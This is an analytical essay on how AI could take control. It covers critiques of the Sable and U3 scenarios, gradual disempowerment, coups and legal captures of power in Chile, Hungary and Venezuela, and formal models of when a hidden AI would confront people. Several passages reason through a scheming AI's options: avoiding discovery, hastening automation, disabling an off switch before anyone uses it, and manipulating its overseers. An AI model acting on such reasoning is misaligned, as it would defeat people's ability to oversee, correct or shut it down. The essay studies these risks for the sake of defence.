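In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a huge effort to secure the internet and the laboratories that make DNA would probably fail, because a superintelligence would find another way. Demski makes the same argument against Buterin's defences. However, Sable is not a superintelligence when it releases the virus. Disconnected networks keep it out of some military laboratories, and U3 leaves some data centres alone because they are strongly defended. But these obstacles don't stop either AI, and Sable releases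 the virus partly because it can't get into those laboratories.

### How many secrets have to hold

Alexander finds the Sable story needlessly dramatic, because each twist gives readers another chance to think the story "sounds kind of crazy". He particularly dislikes the invented technique that makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more chips, since it conveniently produces a single AI that suddenly becomes dangerous. He thinks people would hand the economy to a misaligned AI because it made economic sense. If he is right, Sable could have gained its position without making anyone ill.

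In the video version, Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in words, like a more capable version of current models. The story therefore doesn't have to assume the invented technique, but secrecy is harder because monitors can read words more easily than the strings of numbers in which the book's Sable thinks.

In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier objects more broadly that the book assumes a single superintelligence that other AIs can neither monitor nor counter. Max Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Sable can't improve itself much until after people have lost control, and that the book also allows for thousands of AIs waiting until a change of strategy would be "militarily successful". In a comment on Harms's essay, Collier concedes that some of her wording was too strong, but maintains that the story still needs "a pretty radical discontinuity"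 between the first AI of this kind and earlier systems. In Clymer's story, other AIs do detect the danger, but the defense depends on people believing them.

In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, a reviewer with a background in social science and national security asks why an AI would never go through a period when it might defeat people but might also lose. Any plan in that period would rely on human behaviour, which is hard to predict, and even brilliant schemes sometimes fail. An AI that feared retraining might also have to attack early, when its chances were poor.

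Sable's plan requires at least eight things to stay hidden: the change in its thinking, its influence on its own training, the stolen copy, the replaced public model, the money and helpers, the laboratory work, the sabotage of rivals and the true origin of the disease. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of staying hidden, the chance that all eight would stay hidden would be about 66 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be about 43 percent.

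Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of arithmetic. They write in *Resources for Part II* that a few plausible choices make any particular path very unlikely, but the outcome can still be predictable if many paths lead to it. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they add that their story "arbitrarily follows one route among many". If an AI could try five independent routes, each with a 43 percent chance of success, at least one would work about 94 percent of the time.

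This reply answers the objection that a particular method might fail. It is weaker against the risk of discovery, because an AI caught on its first route may never get to try a second. If any exposure were fatal, its chance would stay at 43 percent however many other routes existed. But exposure might not be fatal. U3 estimates that removing it from OpenEye's machines would take almost six months of human work, and the company would probably be unwilling to spend that long with competitors so close behind.

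Clymer calls his guesses about such a conflict "probably wildly off", and reminds readers who think governments would simply stop U3 that a young programmer, not a superintelligence, wrote its plans. This caution is fair, but it could answer almost any objection. The reader who predicted public rage also doubted that people could make a biological weapon without knowing it, and that 3 percent of humanity could maintain the industry an AI needs. Clymer's laboratory workers see that something has gone horribly wrong, and if even one of them talked, it could expose the plan. The surviving 3 percent would be about 240 million people, many of them starving, and robots do not outnumber human workers until 2031.

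Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer theory, parables and the Sable story where readers would expect evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, which the story only illustrates. They say in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". One of the alternatives they sketch has no sudden breakthrough. People rely on AI more and more and patch its faults as they appear, until one ordinary day the AIs become able to cut humanity out of the loop.

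## Gradual disempowerment: losing control with no attack at all

In every scenario so far, at least one AI seeks power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (ICML 2025) that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to take control. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because none of these can run without people, a dependence that AI could end.

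### Why institutions serve people

People exert influence deliberately when they vote, go on strike or boycott companies. They also have influence they rarely think about, because employers need their work, shops need their business, and governments need their taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned influence matters more than voting. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

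In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of all spending, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and they can afford it mainly because they are paid for their own work. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, so workers could move on to more complex ones. If AI were better at nearly all mental work, they would have few other kinds of work to move to.

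This outcome can happen without any company wanting it, because firms that refuse to rely on AI lose business, as *Superintelligence Strategy* also points out. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers run short of skilled people and turn to AI sooner. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete, so the early signs would be reassuring.

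They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their share of influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The relative kind could feel like progress. Suppose people do all the spending in a hypothetical economy of 100 units. Decades later, the economy has grown to 2,000 units and people spend 200. They spend twice as much as before, but businesses now earn nine-tenths of their revenue from buyers other than people. If AI-run companies then outbid people for land and energy, food and housing could become unaffordable while entertainment stayed almost free.

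Culture depends on people too, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. An ideology could do terrible harm, but one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI could remove this limit by creating and spreading ideas itself. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

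### Soldiers who can refuse

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. When a state gets its revenue from oil instead of taxes, its citizens tend to have less political influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect revenue from AI to have a similar effect.

People also have power over the state because it relies on them as soldiers and police. A government can't badly mistreat the population it recruits from, because its soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand aside during a revolution. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to sign orders. Autonomous weapons would need no soldier's consent, and AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it grew. Such a government would become more powerful while losing its main practical reasons to treat people well.

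In the country with the trusted AI, the cabinet can send soldiers to cut the power to the data centres. If machines replace the soldiers, the cabinet can stop the AI only if the machines obey. The replacement would probably look like an ordinary defence purchase, with a budget and a parliamentary vote, and ministers could truthfully say it would save soldiers' lives.

### How each loss speeds up the others

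Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions that still serve people may not restrain the ones that no longer do, because institutions can use their influence on one another to do harm as easily as to prevent it. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence public policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and each success would bring them more money for the next campaign.

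Trying to fix one system can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can meet their basic needs, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. If the government protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what they read. A country that accepts slower growth to keep people in charge may fall behind countries that don't.

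None of this requires a plot, because companies, governments and individuals respond to incentives that already exist, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. The outcome could still be fatal. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of them.

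### Christiano's two stories

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar process six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He doubts that failure will look like a single malicious AI taking its makers by surprise, although he expects something closer to that if AI advances very quickly. He offers two other stories of how failure might look.

The story he calls "going out with a whimper" begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that people care about. A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages win votes, but nobody can learn that way how to help a voter decide whom to support, because success is so hard to measure. AI makes people much better at reaching measurable goals, so those goals increasingly determine what happens. In the story, police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors own ever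 more valuable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world.

For a while people notice such problems and fix them. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for anyone to design without AI, which also works towards measurable goals. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but experts can reasonably disagree, since people really are getting richer. There is no attack, and there may be no moment when most people agree that they have lost control.

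In the other story, "going out with a bang", some AIs want influence. Training rewards AIs that perform well, so an AI that wants influence has a reason to perform well, and many such systems could end up running companies and public services. At first they are useful and look harmless. Now and then one fails badly. For example, an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a policing system resists when officials try to switch it off. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see one large enough to provoke a serious response.

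In time, society becomes so dependent on these systems that it could not recover if many failed at once. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few systems to misbehave, which worsens the crisis and causes others to fail. Influence-seeking AIs no longer gain by following the rules, because who will hold power after the collapse matters more to their goals. The people who survive face many capable AIs that they probably can't remove.

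Whether this collapse counts as a decisive strike depends on whether the AIs agreed to act together. The collapse is bounded in time, destructive and decisive, but a strike is an act or campaign by an AI, and some of these failures are accidents made worse by frightened people. Other systems turn on people deliberately, and one reviewer of Christiano's post described the story as the classic treacherous turn happening piecemeal across society. If those systems had agreed to act together, the collapse would be a campaign, and so a strike. If each only seized the same opportunity, it would be more like a bank run, in which depositors all choose to withdraw their money but nobody organises the collapse.

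The crisis might not be overt either. Christiano writes that people may find it hard to distinguish from the breakdown of any complex system, or from a conflict in which some humans side with the AIs. As in Clymer's story, stockpiles would help regardless of the cause, whereas deterrence would not work against an accident. The best time to act would be before the crisis, when people could still reduce their dependence on AI, though at great expense.

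Christiano also describes a version without any disaster, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but their response relies on the same automated institutions. They had already lost control before they gave the order, and an earlier drill might have revealed this while something could still be done.

### What researchers considered likely

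Both of Christiano's stories appeared in a survey of AI safety and governance researchers. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report that they invited 135 people in August 2020 and received 75 answers. The respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category:

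- a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's best-known scenario
- Christiano's story of influence-seeking AIs that fail catastrophically
- his story of AIs that pursue easily measured goals
- a war between people that AI makes worse
- deliberate misuse of AI

The median answer for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. But respondents disagreed strongly. For the Bostrom scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 percent, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Sixty-nine percent had lowered their estimate for the Bostrom scenario since entering the field, though perhaps only because other scenarios had come to seem more likely.

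The survey is now dated, and Clarke and his co-authors advise reading it cautiously. The scenarios overlap, and the respondents mostly worked at organisations concerned with AI risk. It also did not ask about strikes, and the scenarios do not always specify whether one occurs. A single AI could dominate the world without attacking anyone, and Christiano's second story may or may not include a strike. The survey does show that in 2020 these researchers did not regard a sudden takeover by one AI as the obvious way for things to go wrong.

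Later work has not settled whether a loss of control would be sudden or gradual. In the interviews summarised in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), takeover by an unaligned AI was the most common account of how AI could cause an existential disaster. But some experts rejected that account's assumptions, and some stressed gradual disempowerment, extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of different risks and the likelihood of catastrophic harm. The risk categories include dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons development, and competition between developers or states. Either could contribute to a sudden loss of control or a gradual one, so the ratings can't show which the experts expect.

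### What a scheming AI could gain

The argument for gradual disempowerment supports the claim that people could lose everything without a strike. This support is theoretical, because it is based on incentives and partial parallels such as oil states, and no society has yet gone through the whole process. The argument is also weak evidence of what an AI with hidden aims would do, since such an AI would have other options, including an attack.

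Still, a scheming AI could benefit from hastening the process. Each time a machine replaces a soldier, official or engineer, there is one fewer person who could refuse an order or cut the power. As an adviser, the AI could recommend automating another department, and as an auditor it could report, perhaps accurately, that human reviewers cause delays. Its recommendations would not stand out, because companies selling automation would give the same advice. Officials would approve every step themselves, as with the fifteen years of maintenance rules.

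Speed matters to such an AI because of its exposure risk. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of discovery each year, and that it would take 20 years for people to lose the ability to stop it. Its chance of remaining hidden for that long would be:

0.95^20 ≈ 36 percent

If the AI could shorten the process to 10 years without attracting attention, its chance of success would rise to about 60 percent. An attack with a 50 percent chance of success would look better than the 20-year plan but worse than the 10-year one. These figures are invented, and the risk of detection would probably change over time. It might fall as people handed monitoring to AI, or rise if the AI acted too aggressively.

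The main drawback for the AI is that gradual disempowerment shifts power to AI systems in general, whose aims may differ from its own. Its makers could replace it with a newer model halfway through, or a competitor's AI could end up running the army. To benefit, it would have to steer the process as well as hasten it, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. Steering would be easier to detect than general enthusiasm for automation, because it would consistently favour one system or its successors. A slow route also gives up the AI's advantage in making decisions quickly, while a sudden attack would exploit the time governments need to agree on a response. An AI might therefore let people disempower themselves for years and still attack at the end if a rival was catching up.

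Defenders could slow gradual disempowerment without knowing whether any AI was scheming. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and its role in lawmaking and the security forces. A rule that kept people in certain military and engineering posts would obstruct both an ordinary commercial trend and a hidden plot. But such rules would cost money, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states to try harder to get around them as the cost rises. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

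### Owners and voters

One objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. If AI made the economy twenty times larger, shareholders would be very rich, and voters could tax them to support everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid technological change. In the industrial revolution, England's landed aristocracy began with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example fits relative disempowerment better than absolute, since an aristocrat could lose influence and remain rich. It also describes a transfer of power between people. Owners of AI companies would find it harder to keep control because, unlike the aristocrats, they would rely on AI to tell them what their property was doing. In Christiano's scenario, investors lose control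 of almost everything they still legally own.

Votes have a similar weakness. Politicians may ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Elections would still take place, but the winners could change little. This could happen without anyone breaking the law. Hungary's government similarly concentrated power after 2010 largely through legislation. Ownership and votes protect people only as long as courts, police and officials, or machines in their place, carry out what owners and voters decide.

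### Whether people would notice and resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, for describing societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says both accounts include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would hold it back. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. They can even react to something before it happens, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause its failure.

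Jedlička therefore thinks a "social singularity" is possible, in which people's expectations of transformative AI cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Countries might adopt AI at different speeds, political movements might form for and against it, and the trend might reverse. If he is right, human control is unlikely to decline smoothly over decades.

Jedlička's criticism identifies a real gap, but it is somewhat too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, regulation and countries that hold back, and argue that these responses weaken as AI spreads, though they don't model how a struggle over AI would unfold. Some of the social forces Jedlička lists could also favour AI. People may grow attached to it, and a society that has reorganised itself around a technology finds it hard to go back.

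To resist a threat in time, people have to notice it, understand it, coordinate, and be able to act. A threat that erodes these abilities becomes steadily harder to stop, a pattern some writers on existential risk call a disempowerment spiral. For example, a criminal gang taking over a city intimidates witnesses and bribes police officers, and each success makes the next one easier. Even with the mayor still in office, the citizens reach a point where they can't recover the city without outside help, which humanity as a whole would not have.

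A spiral of disempowerment can combine gradual and sudden losses. European colonisation of the Americas took centuries, but Cortés and Pizarro overthrew the Aztec and Inca rulers within a few years, by force and with many local allies. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), dependence on AI can weaken society's protection against a catastrophe, and a catastrophe can speed up disempowerment. But people may be able to recover from a severe catastrophe, and they could permanently lose control without one.

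These links also make the overall risk harder to estimate. If a sudden catastrophe and a gradual loss of control were independent and each had a 20 percent chance, people would have a 64 percent chance of avoiding both. If they always happened together, the chance would be 80 percent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against simply multiplying such figures, because the events may overlap or share causes.

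### A late revolt

The best argument that gradual disempowerment only postpones a strike is probably that people might resist, but only after AI runs most of the economy and the army. The AIs might then have to use force, and a takeover that had been peaceful for decades would end in violence.

On AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined that people had delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, and said that the resulting system "could clearly stop you" if you tried to reverse the change. AIs would be doing almost everything in the world and would not want to go back. By then people would have no other workforce to run things.

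Machines that can stop people from regaining control may not need to attack them. If generals order their machines to shut down the data centres and the machines ignore them, the revolt fails without a shot being fired. If crowds march on a power station, automated police might use tear gas or bullets. This would be violent and visible, but it would not be a decisive strike if the crowds had no realistic chance of regaining control. A state that could predict unrest might prevent the march by arresting the organisers or persuading them to stay at home.

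The objection is stronger if people revolt earlier. They might win while some army units still have human crews, or while engineers can still run the grid by hand. An AI that wanted to keep its position would have a reason to disable those crews and engineers, and doing so quickly would meet the definition of a decisive strike. Jedlička's argument makes an early revolt more plausible, since people might react to where AI seemed to be heading. A scheming AI would try to keep the public calm during this period, perhaps by slowing automation whenever opposition grew.

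Even then, people might not realise that an AI was behind the violence. The machines would act for a government that still had human ministers, under laws that parliament had passed. A protester facing a police robot would probably blame the minister who sent it, and the minister might believe he had made the decision himself.

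## Chile in 1973 and Hungary after 2010: seizing power by force and by law

No AI is known to have seized a country, so writers on AI takeover sometimes use human seizures of power as parallels. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares a sudden takeover by a single AI to the Chilean military coup of 1973. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, argues that a takeover could instead be gradual. Hitler and Putin both gained power through democratic processes and then removed the checks on it step by step, and Eisenpress thinks an AI could do the same.

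Both writers also mention the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded within half an hour as trading algorithms reacted to one another. Chin treats it as the precedent for a gradual loss of control, because traders had handed their work over to machines over many years. A coup or a legal capture is closer to an AI takeover that follows a plan, since nobody in the flash crash was trying to seize anything.

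### Chile: two attacks on the same palace

Salvador Allende, a democratic socialist, became president of Chile in 1970. As Chin notes, his coalition's share of the vote rose from 36 percent that year to 44 percent in March 1973, but this gave him little protection against the armed forces.

On 29 June 1973 a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace in Santiago. Carlos Prats, the head of the army, led loyal troops against the regiment and ended the revolt within hours. In August Prats resigned after losing the support of his fellow generals, and President Allende replaced him with Augusto Pinochet, whom he considered loyal. Officers in the navy and air force were secretly planning a much larger coup, and by 9 September Pinochet had joined them.

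Early on 11 September, the navy occupied the port of Valparaíso. The plotters took over the navy and the national police from commanders who had stayed loyal, silenced most of the radio stations that supported the government, and surrounded the palace. Allende refused to resign and said farewell to the country over one of the last stations still broadcasting. Air force jets bombed the palace around noon. Allende killed himself that afternoon as soldiers took the building, and by evening a junta of four commanders was running the country. Some of his supporters fought on in factories and poor districts of Santiago, but they had no army to help them.

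Until the morning of the coup, Allende could legally dismiss the commanders and call his supporters into the streets by radio. The plotters could weaken those powers in secret but not eliminate them. Soldiers and officials will obey a new government only if they know it exists, so a junta has to announce itself. In Clymer's story, U3 likewise has to reveal itself to get governments to surrender.

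The coup was discrete, overt, violent and decisive, which makes it a much better example of an open decisive strike than Yudkowsky's microbes. The attack in June was also discrete, overt and violent, but it failed because most of the army still obeyed the president. By September that had changed, so the point of no return probably came before the navy reached Valparaíso, while Allende was still in office and his army looked much as it had in the winter.

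The June revolt had shown everyone, including Allende, that a coup was possible, but he didn't know which officers to trust, and he promoted the wrong one. A purge might have saved him, or it might have set off the coup sooner.

Chin adds that an AI takeover could happen quickly and with very few warning signs, like a secret human conspiracy, and that a capable AI might organise a coup itself by coordinating events remotely. The paper also describes a loss of control like Chile's as difficult to reverse. The dictatorship lasted 17 years and reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands. But it ended after Pinochet asked voters in 1988 for another eight years as president and about 56 percent refused. He left the presidency in 1990.

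### Hungary: capture by legislation

In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) calls the legal route to unchecked power *executive aggrandisement*. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one through votes and lawful decrees, which lets them present each change as the will of the people. In Turkey, for example, a 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In a coup, by contrast, soldiers or other members of the state elite try to remove the head of government illegally.

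Hungary went through executive aggrandisement under Viktor Orbán. In 2010 his party, Fidesz, and a small ally won about 53 percent of the list vote and just over two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. The following year they passed a new constitution and a new election law. They also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced many senior judges out. The Romanian newspaper Libertatea reported in *Președintele Ungariei și-a semnat propria „demisie” prin modificarea Constituției* that Fidesz then put loyalists in all the key posts that were supposed to be independent, including the presidency and the Constitutional Court.

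By 2026 Fidesz also had many advantages in elections. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), a report by international election observers, describes some of them. In 2024 the authorities redrew more than a third of the single-member constituencies without independent oversight. Members chosen by the governing parties dominated the election commission. Recent amendments had abolished limits on campaign spending, and public broadcasters clearly favoured the government. Since 2022 the government had been able to restrict some rights by decree under a "state of danger" that it kept extending.

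Hungary's capture was quiet rather than covert, because the changes were public and everybody knew who was making them. People disagreed about whether the changes were hostile. Bermeo explains that established democracies change their election laws all the time, so it is difficult to prove that any one change has a bad purpose. Constituency boundaries seem too technical to draw protests, and a government can dismiss the judges and journalists who object as special interests. Haggard (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, a study of sixteen countries, likewise finds that step-by-step abuses divide and disorient the opposition. The fifteen years of maintenance rules in the country with the trusted AI would be hard to oppose for the same reasons, and, unlike in Hungary, nobody would know whom to suspect.

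### The election of April 2026

Orbán had governed for 16 years when Hungary voted on 12 April 2026. Tisza, a new party led by the former Fidesz member Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats, and Orbán conceded the same night. ODIHR concluded that the parties had not competed on equal terms, but that candidates could campaign freely. Observers positively rated the voting in 99 percent of the polling stations they visited and virtually all the counts they watched.

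The election system helped Tisza because it gives the largest party a much larger share of seats than of votes. Fidesz won 135 seats with 54 percent of the vote in 2022, and Tisza won 141 with 53 percent in 2026. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have missed the 133 needed for a two-thirds majority. It could still have formed a government, but bluewin's *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026) points out that the Constitutional Court could then have blocked its reforms.

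With two-thirds of the seats, Tisza could amend the constitution, as Fidesz had. On 13 July parliament voted 139 to 6 to end the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom it had appointed under Orbán. Dawn's *Hungary's parliament okays amendment to oust president* reports that the same amendment set an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which would force out the court's head, an Orbán ally. Sulyok signed the amendment on the last day allowed. According to WTOP News' *Hungary's president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026), the new government had also suspended the news service of public television and radio and closed an office that Orbán's opponents regarded as a tool for intimidating critics.

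Sulyok said the amendment trampled on the rule of law, and Orbán called it tyranny. Both had obvious reasons to object, but some of Magyar's sympathisers are uneasy too. In *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a briefing for pro-democracy campaigners, D-Hub asks how much latitude they should give Tisza and whether the party will reform the rules that now reward its own majority. Tisza has promised a new constitution, with a referendum once it is drafted. Fidesz re-elected Orbán as its leader in June (Jutarnji list, *Orban se nakon sloma vratio u velikom stilu*, 2026).

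According to Libertatea, András Baka, a former president of Hungary's Supreme Court, has said that Orbán's system was designed to survive an election defeat and obstruct the state afterwards. Baka lost his post through Orbán's reforms, so he is not a neutral witness, but the narrow margin above two-thirds supports his claim. Fidesz quietly gained extensive control of the Hungarian state without using soldiers. That control was still reversible because Fidesz had never taken away the voters' ability to remove it, and by April it could probably have stayed in power only by doing something conspicuous, such as falsifying the count.

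### Venezuela: a majority that changed nothing

Bermeo writes that people can win back power as long as some electoral competition survives. One of her examples was Venezuela, where the opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the legislature at the end of 2015, defeating the party that Hugo Chávez founded. Later events in Venezuela were much less encouraging than Hungary's election.

The outgoing legislature filled the supreme court with government supporters. The court suspended enough opposition members to break the opposition's two-thirds majority in the new legislature, then held that legislature in contempt and annulled its laws. In 2017 an assembly of government supporters took over lawmaking. After the 2024 presidential election, the election authority declared Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, the winner without publishing detailed results, while tallies collected by opposition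 volunteers showed him losing badly. Maduro stayed in power until American forces captured him in January 2026, and his vice-president then took over.

A two-thirds majority let Magyar rewrite Hungary's constitution. Venezuela's opposition gained almost nothing from a majority of that size, because the courts and security forces would not let it govern. Most of the steps taken against the opposition looked legal, and none was a decisive strike. But Maduro's government could not keep power quietly once voters had tried to remove it. It suppressed large protests by force, and many foreign governments rejected the 2024 election result.

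Venezuela therefore gives some support to the view that a quiet takeover must eventually become open. This seems to apply when people still have a way to remove their rulers and try to use it. A more careful ruler would have disabled it earlier, while few people were thinking about it. The off switch is the equivalent of the vote for an AI, which would do best to disable the switch before anyone tried to use it.

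*Democracy in Trouble* examines more systematically why some democracies survive such rulers, pairing countries where democracy survived with similar ones where it broke down. The rulers used much the same tactics in both groups, attacking the media, the courts and civil society. Where democracy survived, the rulers had lost their positions through serious blunders. Hungary fits this pattern, since Magyar broke with Fidesz in 2024 during a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. A ruler's blunders are easier to find after he has lost, so the pattern may be less clear than it looks. If the pattern is real, it is bad news, because a superhuman AI might make fewer such mistakes.

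### Where the comparison breaks down

Human rulers need many helpers, who have interests of their own. The Chilean plotters needed the leaders of several services and thousands of soldiers, any of whom might have warned Allende or refused to fire. Orbán lost to a former member of his own party, and the president he was counting on signed the amendment that removed him. An AI that can copy itself, an advantage Eisenpress emphasises, might fill the posts of soldiers, judges, broadcasters and election officials with systems that share its goals.

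Rulers also grow old, so opponents who can't defeat a dictator can often outlive him. Pinochet was 72 when he lost his plebiscite. An AI doesn't age, but developers currently replace their models every few months, which makes its position less secure than a dictator's in that respect. To outlast its opponents, it would first have to control the choice of its successor, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

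Even a dictator needs his country's people, but an AI with enough robots would not. While robots are scarce, however, an AI depends on people more than Pinochet did, because it can't drive a truck or guard a door. Eisenpress suggests it could bargain with people by threatening cyberattacks or bioterrorism, but they would then know they had an enemy.

Captured countries can also get help from abroad. The European Union withheld billions from Hungary over the rule of law, and it took a foreign army to remove Maduro. If AI captured every country, no free country would be left to help.

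Another difference is that Orbán had to publish his laws and Chile's junta had to announce itself, while an AI might need to do neither. The historical record may also make successful seizures of power look more open than they have to be, because historians can study only the ones that somebody noticed. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that companies may at first use their most advanced systems only internally, and that power could then build up undetected and disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly.

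An election also takes place on a fixed date, whether or not voters suspect their government of anything, so Hungarians could vote Orbán out without first proving that he had captured the state. People who rely on an AI have no such date, and may not try to switch it off until they have a reason to fear it. The closest equivalent would be a compulsory annual shutdown drill, provided that someone other than the AI ran it and checked the result.

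## A model of when a hidden AI would turn on people

A compulsory shutdown drill on a fixed date would also give a hidden AI a deadline. If the AI expected the drill to expose it, it would have to decide beforehand whether to attack with whatever chance of success it had by then. It always faces a milder version of this choice, because people might discover it in any month, so waiting is worthwhile only if the likely gain outweighs the risk of discovery.

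### Compliance or confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, turns this choice into a mathematical model. Time passes in steps. An AI that complies collects a reward at each step, but people may then shut it down for good. An AI that confronts people pays a cost once, and after that nobody can ever shut it down. The model has four variables:

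- *r* is the reward the AI gets for each step in which it keeps running, measured by its own goals.
- *p* is the chance, at each step, that people shut it down.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much the AI cares about the future. At 0.99, a reward one step from now is worth 99 percent of the same reward today.
- *C* is the cost of confrontation, such as the resources it uses up or the damage the AI suffers.

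An AI that always complies can expect a total reward of

*r* ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

An AI that confronts people immediately gives up one step's reward, pays *C*, and collects *r* at every later step:

γ*r* ÷ (1 − γ) − *C*

Saklakov calls the second amount minus the first the confrontation incentive, Δ (delta). If Δ is above zero, confrontation pays. With *r* set to 1, this happens whenever *C* is below

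*C*\* = γ ÷ (1 − γ) − 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

For an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, compliance is worth 50.25 and confrontation is worth 99 before subtracting losses from the conflict. The AI would therefore accept losses of up to 48.75 steps' worth of reward to be free of people. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown, it would accept only about 3.74. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50 percent chance of shutdown per step would not confront people even if the conflict caused no losses, because it would have to forgo a reward now to protect future rewards it hardly values.

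In this model, the AI earns the same reward per step whether or not it has taken over, so all it gains from confrontation is safety from people. If *p* is zero, Δ equals −(*r* + *C*), and confrontation is a pure loss. For the AI with a discount factor of 0.99, the highest acceptable *C* falls from about 49 steps' reward to 8 if the chance of shutdown drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. At 0.01 percent, the AI would not confront people even if *C* were zero. A real AI might have other reasons to confront people, such as wanting the land they live on, but it could act on those without hurry once people were no longer a threat.

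*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the AI will fight. If people can override an AI, it is less likely to achieve almost any goal that it regards as settled. It could remove those people, comply with them, make itself indispensable or influence their decisions, and it would choose whichever response had the smallest downside for it.

Clark argues that even an AI that truly wanted everyone to be well off might manipulate its overseers. Suppose 100 officials have the power to override the AI in a country of 10 million equally happy people. Ruining the lives of all 100 would reduce the welfare the AI is trying to maximise by a hundred-thousandth, so a very small gain in security could outweigh the loss. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that is unsure of its goals or thinks people might correct its mistakes, because such an AI would have a reason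 to keep the override.

Saklakov makes a stronger claim, that almost every misaligned AI would have a positive incentive to confront people. The claim rests on the proofs that optimal strategies for most randomly chosen goals avoid shutdown. But avoiding shutdown has drawbacks, and confrontation is the better choice for the AI in only two of Saklakov's six numerical examples. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the proofs also don't establish that AIs would cause a catastrophe. An AI might like to keep its options open, as people do, without wanting to disempower humanity to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that an AI may have several goals, and that surviving could serve one of them without serving them as a whole. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what an AI's choice would depend on than for predicting what most AIs would choose.

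### Trust or pre-emption

People can also act first. Saklakov represents this as a game in which people either trust the AI or try to shut it down pre-emptively, while the AI either cooperates or fights:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust** | Both do well | The AI takes over, and people suffer a catastrophe |
| **People pre-empt** | People lose the AI's services, and the AI gets nothing | Both pay heavily, but people do better than if they had trusted it |

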